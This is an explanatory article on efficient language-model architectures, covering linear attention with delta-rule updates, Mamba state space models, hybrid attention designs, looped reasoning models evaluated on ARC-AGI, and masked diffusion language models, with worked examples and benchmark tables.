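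With keys and values of size 128, S has 16,384 numbers per head. Ordinary attention stores that many for every 64 tokens, so after 128,000 tokens its cache would be 2,000 times as large as S.

Early versions of linear attention were much less accurate than ordinary attention. The exponential gives the best-matching key far more weight than the others, while a plain product separates them less sharply. The additive rule also never removes anything. Suppose keys have three entries and values are single numbers, so S is a row of three numbers. A text mentions a meeting at 3 o'clock, and the model writes the value 3 with the key (1, 0, 0). The meeting is later moved to 5 o'clock, and the model writes 5 with the same key. S is now (8, 0, 0), so a query for the meeting time returns 8.

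### Overwriting old values

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber addressed this in 2021 with the delta rule, which is the basis of an architecture called DeltaNet. Before writing, the model reads the value that the memory currently returns for the new key, S_(t−1)k_t, and adds only the difference between that and the new value. The update is

S_t = S_(t−1)(I − b_t k_t k_tᵀ) + b_t v_t k_tᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, keys have length one, and b_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the token. If b_t is 1, the first term erases the old value and the second writes the new one. In the example, the memory returns 3 for the key (1, 0, 0), so the model adds 2 and S becomes (5, 0, 0). With b_t = 0.5 it would add 1, and a query would return 4.

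The delta rule dates from 1960, when Widrow and Hoff used it to train simple networks. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* that each write is one step of gradient descent on the squared error between Sk and v, with b_t as the learning rate. The layer in effect trains a small model of the text as it processes it.

The delta rule leaves other stored values unchanged only if the new key is at right angles to the other keys in use. Suppose that S is (5, 7, 0) and the model writes the value 1 with the key (0.6, 0.8, 0), which overlaps with the first two keys. The memory returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.6 for this key, so the model adds −7.6 times the key, and S becomes (0.44, 0.92, 0). The new key now returns 1, but the stored meeting time has changed from 5 to 0.44. Hartl and colleagues, at Johannes Kepler University in Linz,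 propose a variant that changes a stored pair only if both its key and its value overlap with the new ones. In their tests, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, it was competitive with other forms of linear attention and often better.

DeltaNet was at first hard to train efficiently. A GPU needs to process many tokens at once, but each matrix S_t depends on the one before. With the additive rule, the software can split a text into chunks, compute scores within each chunk much as in ordinary attention, and pass S from one chunk to the next. But with the delta rule, what the model writes for one token also depends on what it wrote for all earlier tokens.

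Songlin Yang of MIT and her colleagues solved this in 2024. The factors I − b_t k_t k_tᵀ are generalised Householder matrices. Multiplying many of them gives the identity matrix minus a sum with one simple term per token, so the software can calculate the combined effect of a whole chunk with a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly.

### Forgetting

DeltaNet can replace a value if it meets the same key again, but it can't clear out information that has stopped being useful. Gated DeltaNet, from MIT and Nvidia, adds a decay factor a_t between 0 and 1, which the model also computes from the current token:

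S_t = a_t S_(t−1)(I − b_t k_t k_tᵀ) + b_t v_t k_tᵀ

When the text changes subject, a small a_t can erase most of the memory in one step. But a_t multiplies the whole matrix, so the model can't discard one part and keep another.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, removed this restriction. The report comes from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K2, and Yang is one of its authors. In their version, Kimi Delta Attention, each column of S has its own decay factor. Suppose that S is (3, 7, 4) and the model writes 5 with the key (1, 0, 0), with b_t = 1:

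| Rule | Decay factors | S after the write |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | None | (8, 7, 4) |
| DeltaNet | None | (5, 7, 4) |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.5 for all columns | (5, 3.5, 2) |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.9 for the second column, 0.1 for the third | (5, 6.3, 0.4) |

Cerruti and colleagues compared DeltaNet and its successors in models with 350 million parameters trained on 15 billion tokens. Kimi Delta Attention, trained with Muon, reached the lowest loss, and Gated DeltaNet, trained with AdamW, was the fastest to train. By the 6ND rule, each run would take less than a day on four A100s, so a university group can compare many designs at this size.

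Separate decay factors also worked better in larger models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 percentage points.

### State space models

A parallel line of research arrived at nearly the same kind of layer from signal processing. A state space model describes a system that changes continuously over time:

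dh/dt = Ah + Bx and y = Cᵀh

Here x is the input, h is the state vector, and y is the output. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, B how the input changes it, and C how the output is computed from it. S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré developed at Stanford, made such models practical for long sequences by giving A a special structure. But S4 treated every input the same way, so it couldn't store an important word and ignore an unimportant one.

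Albert Gu, by then at Carnegie Mellon, and Tri Dao of Princeton, who had earlier led the work on FlashAttention, changed this with Mamba in 2023. Text arrives in steps, so they used a step-by-step form of the equation:

h_t = e^(ΔA) h_(t−1) + ΔB x_t

Mamba computes Δ, B and C from the current token. The entries of A are negative, so a large Δ makes the old state fade and gives the new token more weight, while a Δ near zero leaves the state almost unchanged.

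Mamba-2 simplified A to a single number for each head. The update then has the same form as linear attention with a decay factor, where B acts as the key, x as the value and C as the query. Mamba-2 lacks the delta rule, so it can fade old values but not overwrite a particular one.

Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, published a successor in March 2026 with three main changes:

- Each update uses the previous token's input as well as the current one, which approximates the continuous equation more accurately.
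- The state can rotate as well as shrink. To keep track of whether a text has contained an odd number of ones, for example, a model can turn the state by 180 degrees at each one. Mamba-3 solved this task perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.
- An optional multi-input version writes several vectors to the state at once. Updating Mamba's state takes only about 2.5 operations per byte that the GPU reads, far below the 295 that an H100 could perform. The multi-input version does up to four times as much arithmetic in about the same time.

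Lahoti and colleagues trained each architecture at four sizes on 100 billion tokens and measured average accuracy, in per cent, over seven tests of language understanding and common sense:

| Model | 180M | 440M | 880M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 42.8 | 49.6 | 52.8 | 55.4 |
| Mamba-2 | 42.9 | 49.6 | 53.4 | 55.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 43.2 | 49.7 | 53.7 | 55.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 54.4 | 56.4 |
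| Mamba-3, multi-input | 43.5 | 51.0 | 55.3 | 57.6 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 was 0.6 points better than Gated DeltaNet, and the multi-input version of Mamba-3 was 1.8 points better. Lahoti and colleagues made the multi-input version's feed-forward networks slightly narrower so that it wouldn't have more parameters than the basic version. However, it trains more slowly because its GPU code takes about twice as long. The basic version's lead over Gated DeltaNet is small at every size, and at most 0.2 points at the two smallest.

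In a separate test with 440-million-parameter models, Mamba-3 used half the state size of Mamba-2 and reached about the same perplexity. A GPU reads the whole state for every token it generates, so a smaller state makes generation faster.

The speed advantage over transformers depends on sequence length. Mamba-3 took about as long as Llama-3.2-1B, a transformer of similar size, to process a 512-token prompt and generate another 512 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, the transformer took seven times as long as Mamba-3.

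### Why exact recall fails

A matrix S with 128 columns can return exact, arbitrary values for at most 128 keys, because at most 128 vectors of that size can be linearly independent. Beyond 128 keys, new keys overlap with old ones, and writes disturb stored values. A model has many heads and layers, so its total capacity is larger but still fixed. Ordinary attention instead keeps every key and value and can look up any of them.

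Average scores on short tests hide this weakness because the questions require little recall. Lahoti and colleagues therefore gave their 1.5-billion-parameter models texts of up to 2,048 tokens and asked for information from them. They also trained a hybrid with one ordinary attention layer for every five Mamba-3 layers. The scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-3 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
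| SWDE, extracting facts from web pages | 48.9 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| FDA, extracting facts from documents | 58.4 | 23.4 | 65.9 |
| SQuAD, questions about a passage | 46.6 | 40.1 | 47.0 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge questions | 67.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |

Mamba-3 scored only three points below the transformer on TriviaQA, where a model can answer some questions from knowledge stored in its weights, but 35 points below it on the FDA documents. The multi-input version did somewhat better, with 29.3% on the FDA documents and 36.3% on the web pages, but was still well below the transformer. The hybrid, which uses attention in one layer out of six, beat the transformer on three of the four tests.

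Fixed-size memories did have an advantage on texts longer than the 2,048-token texts used to train all these models. In the easiest of three tests that hide a piece of information in a long text, the transformer found it every time at 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, the transformer never found it, while Mamba-3 still found it 88% of the time. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the transformer failed because of how it encodes positions, so the result may not apply to all transformers.

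Better update rules also improve recall. Zhang and colleagues trained tiny two-layer models to repeat a random sequence backwards and to look up values by their keys. On sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, Kimi Delta Attention was more accurate than Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba-2 failed on both tasks. But the researchers call long-context retrieval the main bottleneck of purely linear models, and Moonshot's own design keeps some ordinary attention.

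### The Kimi Linear comparison

The best controlled test of a hybrid at a substantial size is in *Kimi Linear*. Moonshot trained three mixture-of-experts models on the same 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active per token. One used only full attention, in a form called MLA that compresses the cached keys and values. The other two had three linear-attention layers for every MLA layer, with either Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention. By the 6ND rule, each run took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take about 20 months on four A100s.

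The ratio of three linear layers to one attention layer came from tests on smaller models. Validation perplexity was 5.77 with attention in every layer, 5.66 with one linear layer per attention layer, 5.65 with three, 5.70 with seven and 5.82 with fifteen. The difference between one and three linear layers is tiny, but three make the model more efficient to run.

In the main comparison, the models scored:

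| Test | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| RULER, recall from 128,000 tokens | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Average of eight long-text scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear matched or beat full attention on every test in this table, although the mathematics scores were nearly equal. Three of its eight long-text scores were lower than those of full attention. After fine-tuning, it led by 5 points on GPQA Diamond, the set of PhD-level science questions, but by less than one point on the 2025 AIME. It also improved faster than the full-attention model during reinforcement learning on mathematics.

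Kimi Linear's long-text result also depended on a design choice outside the linear layers. Most transformers encode each token's position in its queries and keys, but Kimi Linear's attention layers do not, because the linear layers already track token order. When Moonshot restored the usual position encoding, the model's long-text average fell from 54.5 to 51.8, slightly below that of full attention.

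Moonshot was testing its own invention. However, in a series of smaller runs, the group tuned the training settings for full attention and then reused them for Kimi Linear, which makes a bias towards Kimi Linear less likely. The hybrid still needed less compute to reach the same loss.

Three quarters of the layers have no growing cache, so the total cache is up to 75% smaller. Processing a prompt took about as long as with full attention at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, but was 2.9 times faster at one million. Generation throughput at that length was up to six times as high, partly because the smaller caches leave room for more texts at once.

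Large models have since adopted the design. According to SGLang, a software project for serving language models, 69 of the 93 layers in Moonshot's Kimi K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer.

### What each kind of layer does

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) contradicts the natural guess that the linear layers handle recent text and attention handles the distant past. The researchers let two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, read a context and then deleted either the key-value cache or the fixed-size memory before asking a question.

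With only the cache, the models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up entries in a small dictionary or list, but with only the fixed-size memory, their accuracy fell to zero, even for very short lists. But when the context told the models to answer in a certain language, they did so 70 to 79% of the time with only the fixed-size memory, compared with about 1% with only the cache. A model with only the cache could still name the language if asked.

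Deleting half of a model's memory puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which might explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the fixed-size memory from another. Each context contained its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99% of cases, the models gave the dictionary value from the first context in the language specified by the second.

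The fixed-size memory kept approximate information about the input. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only this memory often wrongly identified "sleep" as a word from the list. They also wrongly identified "sunlight" after input that included "sunflower" and "moonlight".

Purely linear models can recall some exact details, so the complete failure here probably occurs because the layers specialise during training. When attention can look up details, training puts little pressure on the linear layers to learn to do the same.

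The two kinds of layer also depend on each other. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public hybrids with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. In all of them, a few numbers in the vectors that pass between layers grew extremely large just before an attention layer. In six smaller research models, deleting the four largest of these numbers at the input of each attention layer lowered average accuracy by 22 to 64%. Quantisation tends to damage vectors with such outliers, so compressing a hybrid may require special care with the inputs to its attention layers.

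### Converting a trained transformer

A university group can't pre-train a competitive hybrid, but it can convert a transformer that a company has already trained. The feed-forward networks, which hold most of the weights, carry over to the new model. Only some of the attention layers need replacing, and the original model can serve as the teacher. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, a project with researchers from MIT, the Allen Institute for AI and other organisations, proceeded as follows:

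1. Replace every attention layer with Gated DeltaNet. Copy the weights that produce queries, keys, values and outputs, and start the new parts, such as the decay factors, at random.
2. Train the new layers on 100 million tokens so that the output of each one matches that of the layer it replaced.
3. Train the whole model on 600 million tokens to match the original's probabilities for the next token.
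4. Put back one original attention layer, repeat the training and measure how much closer the model's probabilities come to the original's. Do this separately for every layer.
5. Keep attention in the layers that helped most, use linear attention in the rest, and train this hybrid in the same way.

For a 3-billion-parameter model, steps 2 and 3 take about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, including the teacher's calculations. Four A100s would need about ten hours.

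Several earlier projects had reported that a converted model could do without ordinary attention entirely. Li and colleagues found that this conclusion rested on tests that hardly use the memory. On questions about common sense, a converted model did well even if each token could attend only to a window of 16 tokens. With a single full attention layer, the converted hybrids came close to the original on such questions. On RULER, which tests recall from long texts, scores rose steadily with the number of attention layers:

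| Original model | Original score | Attention in a quarter of layers | Attention in a third of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87.4% | 54.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 85.8% | 91.1% |

Conversion thus takes much less compute than pre-training a hybrid but harms recall more, especially in small models. Kimi Linear also has attention in a quarter of its layers, yet it scored higher on RULER than its full-attention counterpart. A model trained as a hybrid from the start can learn to handle exact recall in its few attention layers, whereas in a finished transformer exact recall may depend on many layers.

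It therefore matters which layers keep their attention. Spacing them evenly, as most pre-trained hybrids do, gave worse recall than choosing them with Li and colleagues' method. But that method tests the layers one by one, which takes more compute than the conversion itself. Li and colleagues say selection takes 5 to 6 billion tokens, while *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 billion for the same method. The higher figure fits the published procedure better, since 700 million tokens for each of 36 layers comes to about 25 billion. Selection for the 3-billion-parameter model would then take four A100s two weeks.

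Lan and colleagues, from Fudan University, ByteDance and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, found a way to choose all the layers at once. They first train a linear replacement for every attention layer, and then run both versions side by side and mix their outputs:

output = g × attention + (1 − g) × linear attention

Each layer has its own g, which starts at 1. The software freezes all the weights and trains only the g values, using long texts with hidden passwords that the model has to repeat. A penalty on the sum of the g values pushes each layer towards linear attention unless that makes the model's internal vectors differ too much from the original's. The layers with the highest g keep their attention. Because the software trains all the g values at once, the method can detect that two layers do the same job and only one needs to keep its attention. The selection step takes 20 million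 tokens, a thousandth of the paper's estimate for the earlier method.

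## Models that loop and models that write in parallel

An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once and writes one new token at a time. Small teams have tried to change both. Looped models apply the same layers many times, so they can do more computation without more parameters. Diffusion language models fill in many tokens at once, over several rounds. The boldest claims concern tiny looped models, which beat large language models at some puzzles in 2025.

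### Refining an answer in a loop

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a looped model with 27 million parameters. The work came from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, and Tsinghua University. HRM has two four-layer networks, each with its own hidden state. The fast network updates its state twice for every update the slow one makes, an arrangement inspired by fast and slow rhythms in the brain. After two such cycles, the model reads its answer from the slow network's state.

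Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified this design at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has about 7 million parameters and a single network of two layers. It keeps three sets of vectors: the question x, the current answer y and a hidden state z for intermediate work. For a Sudoku, training proceeds as follows:

1. Convert the unfinished grid into x, and give y and z fixed starting values.
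2. Apply the network to x, y and z to get a new z. Do this six times.
3. Apply the same network to y and z, without x, to get a new y. The absence of x is what tells the network to revise the answer this time.
4. Run steps 2 and 3 three times in all. Compute gradients only for the last run, which saves memory.
5. Compare y with the solved grid and update the weights. Keep y and z, and return to step 2 for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if the model predicts that its answer is correct.

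Each round applies the same two-layer network 21 times, equivalent to 42 layers. At test time the model always runs all 16 rounds, equivalent to 672 layers.

These were company projects, but a university group could have afforded them. Training TRM took less than 36 hours on one L40S GPU for Sudoku, less than a day on four L40S GPUs for mazes, and about three days on four H100s for ARC-AGI. Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, and Canada's public research computing service provided some of the computing time.

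ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks made of visual puzzles. In the first two versions, each puzzle has two or three pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has two attempts at applying that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, for example, each input has two panels and the output marks the cells that are filled in both. Jolicoeur-Martineau compared these scores, in per cent:

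| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no loop | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unknown | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
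| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |

The small models had trained on 1,000 Sudokus or mazes of the type used in the test, while the language models had no such training. A conventional program can already solve any Sudoku almost instantly. The result is interesting because a tiny network could learn a method from so few examples.

Most of TRM's advantage over HRM on Sudoku came from how it computes gradients. HRM traces the error back through only the last two of its network applications, assuming that its hidden states have stopped changing by then, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they hadn't. When she trained TRM with HRM's shortcut, its score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. Doubling TRM's number of layers also lowered the score, to 79.5%, probably because the larger network memorised more of the 1,000 training puzzles.

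### Where the ARC-AGI scores come from

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles that HRM's developers had never seen. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 32% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 41% on the public puzzles. ARC Prize called the 32% impressive for such a small model, but its experiments contradicted the brain-based explanation of HRM's performance. When ARC Prize replaced HRM's two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the transformer came within about five points of HRM without any tuning.

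The outer loop, which feeds the model's state back in for another round, mattered much more. Going from one round to two during training raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. The extra rounds helped mainly when used during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both used only one at test time.

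HRM also trained on the example pairs from the 400 puzzles in the evaluation set, in up to 1,000 variants each with rotated grids or swapped colours. The training data left out the final grids that count towards the score, so this isn't cheating, but it differs from a language model reading new examples in its prompt. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from the training data, HRM still scored 31%, so most of its performance came from learning these particular puzzles.

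When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives the new grid and an identification number for the puzzle, but not the examples. It must have learned during training which rule goes with that number, so it can't attempt a new puzzle without further training. TRM works in the same way. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Western University in Canada, reports that a trained TRM's score fell from 40% to zero when it was given the wrong numbers.

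They also measured how much TRM gained from voting. It normally solves 1,000 variants of each puzzle and submits the most common answer. With a single attempt at the original puzzle, it scored 29.25%. More rounds at test time added little, raising accuracy from 38.25% after the first round to 40.5% after the fourth.

These results might suggest that looping hardly matters, but that depends on the task. Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained the earlier models with the same data and tests, and compared them with a model that had no loop. They then combined the most useful features in a model with 13.6 million parameters. The scores, in per cent, were:

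| Task | No loop | HRM | TRM | New looped model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 98.4 |
| Mazes | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Arithmetic with results outside the training range | 7.5 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 71.2 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 11.7 |

The looped models did far better than the model without a loop on Sudoku and mazes, which take many dependent steps to solve, but on ARC-AGI-1 the model without a loop came within seven points of HRM. Separate fast and slow networks had no consistent advantage over a single shared one.

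They also found that splitting a batch into parts can lower accuracy, which is a problem for groups with little hardware. When a batch is too large for a GPU, researchers usually process it in parts and add up the gradients, which should give nearly the same update as processing it all at once. On a task based on the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, accuracy in unfamiliar cases was 63.2% when the software processed 8,192 examples at once and 37.7% when it split them into four parts.

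### Pathway's model and the current standings

In August 2026 the company Pathway presented a looped model that doesn't need puzzle numbers. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-million-parameter model that reads a puzzle's examples into a recurrent memory related to linear attention, refines a hidden state over several steps and then outputs the grid. Its weights don't change at test time, and its training data excluded the examples from the evaluation puzzles, so it has to infer the rule from the examples it reads. This is a harder task than HRM's and TRM's.

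BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an H200, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. Pathway compared this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its low reasoning setting, which scored 34.2% for about $0.008 per puzzle after a price cut. But the BDH-CQ figure covers only hardware time, while the Luna figure is the price OpenAI charges customers.

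The score has little outside confirmation. The paper mentions an independent audit that reproduced it, but the auditors, from Bielik AI and New York University, are among the paper's authors. They tested the model without access to its weights, and the details of its design and training remain secret. TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT* quotes praise from Łukasz Kaiser, a co-author of the original transformer paper, and from an Amazon Web Services employee, but neither quotation describes a test of the model. The score also comes from public puzzles. ARC Prize verifies results on hidden puzzles, where HRM's score was nine points lower.

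The model's developers found clear limits when they tested it on new puzzles that required sorting coloured bars by height. The examples had two to four bars. The model was nearly always right with up to five bars, but solved 8 of 24 puzzles with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. When one of the examples had eight bars, it solved 13 of 24.

Large models have since far exceeded all of these scores. By 20 November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with interactive environments. Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

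Tiny models therefore no longer outperform leading language models at these puzzles. Their remaining advantage is cost, but HRM was more expensive than the leading models. Its test cost $1.48 per puzzle because each run included training, while TechRadar reports that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score 97 to 98% at $0.50 to $0.60 per puzzle.

### A looped language model

None of these small models can hold a conversation or write a program. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped language model called Huginn to find out whether loops help with language in general. Researchers at the University of Maryland and the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen led the project.

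Huginn has eight layers. Two convert the text into internal vectors e, the next four form the loop, and the last two predict the next token. The loop starts from random vectors s₀ and repeats the calculation

s_i = R(e, s_(i−1))

where R stands for the four looped layers. Feeding in e every time keeps the text in view however long the loop runs. During training, the software chose the number of repetitions at random, with an average of 32, so that users could later choose a number to suit the task. With 32 repetitions, Huginn is 132 layers deep.

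The first two large training runs failed. In one, the loop made the vectors of all the tokens the same. In the other, the model learned to ignore the previous state, so extra repetitions changed nothing. Neither problem had appeared in small tests. A different arrangement of the normalisation steps and a lower learning rate solved both.

Huginn has only 3.5 billion parameters, but training it took about as much compute per token as training a 32-billion-parameter transformer. Training on 800 billion tokens took roughly 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take four A100s about ten years. The group used 4,096 GPUs of Frontier, a public supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and had enough time for only one full run.

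The benefit was greatest in mathematics. After 180 billion tokens, Huginn solved 10.2% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, while a copy trained with a single pass through the looped layers solved 2.2%. The final version solved 42.1%, compared with 28.9% for OLMo-7B, an open model from July 2024 with twice as many parameters, and 66.2% for OLMo-2-7B, released that November. Looping adds computation but no capacity to store facts, and on MMLU, which requires more knowledge, Huginn scored 31.4% and OLMo-2-7B 60.6%.

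Geiping and colleagues hoped that a model could reason in its internal vectors instead of writing out its steps. The evidence for this is weak. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little sign of structured reasoning inside Huginn's loop. The model did much better on GSM8K when it could write out its steps, and adding repetitions could not make up the difference. *Parcae* (2026), a study of other looped models, found that the gains from extra repetitions at test time level off predictably.

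### Loops at equal compute

Huginn's single-pass copy had the same number of parameters but did far less computation, so the comparison doesn't show whether looping is better than using the same compute on an ordinary model. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) points out that looping a model N times during pre-training multiplies the training compute by about N. Looping also slows generation, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that it enlarges the key-value cache because standard software stores separate keys and values for every repetition.

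Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, made the comparison at equal compute. They trained 116 models using Karpathy's nanochat code. All had a depth of 20 layers, but some reached it by repeating a smaller block two, four or eight times. The largest of these runs took 2.15 × 10^19 FLOP, about half a day on four A100s. They fitted the usual scaling law with a new measure of size:

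effective parameters = N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

Here N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_loop is the number inside the loop, and r is the number of repetitions. The exponent would be 1 if repeating a block were as good as adding new layers, and 0 if repetition did nothing.

Suppose a model has about 210 million parameters outside the loop and 200 million inside it, and the loop runs four times. Since 4^0.46 is about 1.9, the model performs like an ordinary one with 210 + 1.9 × 200 ≈ 590 million parameters, but it takes as much compute as one with 210 + 4 × 200 ≈ 1,010 million. In a check with about 20 times the compute of the largest original runs, the looped model was still behind by a similar margin.

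This comparison also has a drawback, because the looped models had fewer parameters than the ordinary ones. Designers can avoid this with mixture-of-experts models, which can gain parameters without needing more compute. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, used this property to match looped and ordinary models on compute per token, total parameters and key-value cache at the same time. In one of its looped models, the middle six of 12 layers run twice. To offset the compute for the six extra layer executions, the designers narrowed the model's vectors from 1,280 numbers to 1,056. They raised the number of experts in each layer from 192 to 288 to restore the parameter count.

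Looping helped under these conditions. Across models with up to 54 billion parameters, SMELT needed 6.8 to 18.0% less training compute to reach the same loss. The advantage grew with scale over the range tested and was largest on computer code. Running the loop twice worked better than running it three or four times, so the best design uses far fewer than Huginn's 32 repetitions.

Researchers disagree about why experts improve looped models. Lee, Biloki and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models*, found that tokens go to different experts on each pass, so the second pass doesn't just repeat the first. In SMELT, the experts used in the two passes overlapped substantially, and the second pass mostly strengthened the changes made by the first. It also directed more attention to relevant words.

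Looping has so far produced a modest saving in compute for language models, a much smaller gain than the Sudoku scores might suggest. The clearest evidence for this saving comes from runs so large that few university groups could afford them without a partner such as ByteDance.

### Filling in masked text

Diffusion language models do not have to write from left to right. The name comes from image generators, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. For text, the noise is usually a mask, a special token that hides a word. BERT also learned to fill in masked words, but its training always hid about 15% of the text, so it was not trained to write from a fully masked passage.

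A diffusion model learns to fill in any amount. For each training text, the software picks a fraction t between 0 and 1 at random and masks each token with probability t. The loss is

L = −(1/t) × Σ log p(x_i)

where the sum runs over the masked tokens and p(x_i) is the probability that the model gives to the original token. The model can use the words on both sides of a gap. Dividing by t keeps heavily masked texts, which have more gaps, from dominating the training.

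Suppose t is 0.5 and the software hides two words of "The cat sat down", "cat" and "down". If the model gives them probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, the loss is 2 × (1.39 + 0.69) = 4.16. An ordinary language model would compute a loss for all four words in one pass, while this one learns from only two.

To write an answer, the software proceeds in rounds:

1. Put a fixed number of masks after the prompt.
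2. Have the model predict a token for every mask.
3. Keep the predictions with the highest probabilities and mask the others again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no masks remain.

In each round, the model predicts the missing tokens separately, so the combination can make no sense. If a sentence about a flight could end in "New York" or "Los Angeles", the model might give "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each, and do the same for "York" and "Angeles". Filling both gaps at once could then produce "New Angeles". Filling one gap per round avoids this, but then the model is no faster than an ordinary one.

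University researchers developed much of the method. In October 2023 a Stanford group trained a model to estimate, for each position, how much more likely another token was than the current one. The group tried several kinds of noise, and masking worked best, according to *Text Generation by Diffusion*. In 2024 a Cornell group showed that, with masking, the training objective reduces to the simple loss above. Stefano Ermon of the Stanford group and Volodymyr Kuleshov of the Cornell group later co-founded Inception, which sells diffusion language models.

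In 2025 researchers at Renmin University in Beijing and the company Ant Group scaled up the approach with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. They reported results comparable to those of Llama 3 8B, an ordinary transformer of the same size. By the 6ND rule the run took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take four A100s seven years, so this too was beyond a typical university group.

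### Speed and quality in 2026

Diffusion can speed up generation for a single user because each reading of the weights yields several tokens instead of one. A diffusion model that writes 256 tokens in 64 rounds produces four tokens per reading. For a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, this would raise the limit from about 240 tokens per second to about 960.

In return, the model does 64 times as much arithmetic per finished token as an ordinary one with a key-value cache, because every round recalculates all 256 positions. For one user this adds almost no time, since the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. But processing 256 positions at once already comes close to the limit of an H100, which can do roughly 295 operations per byte it reads from memory. The advantage could disappear on a server with many users, where an ordinary model reads its weights once to serve many requests.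 A later Cornell method, block diffusion, reduces the extra work by writing text one block at a time and caching the finished blocks.

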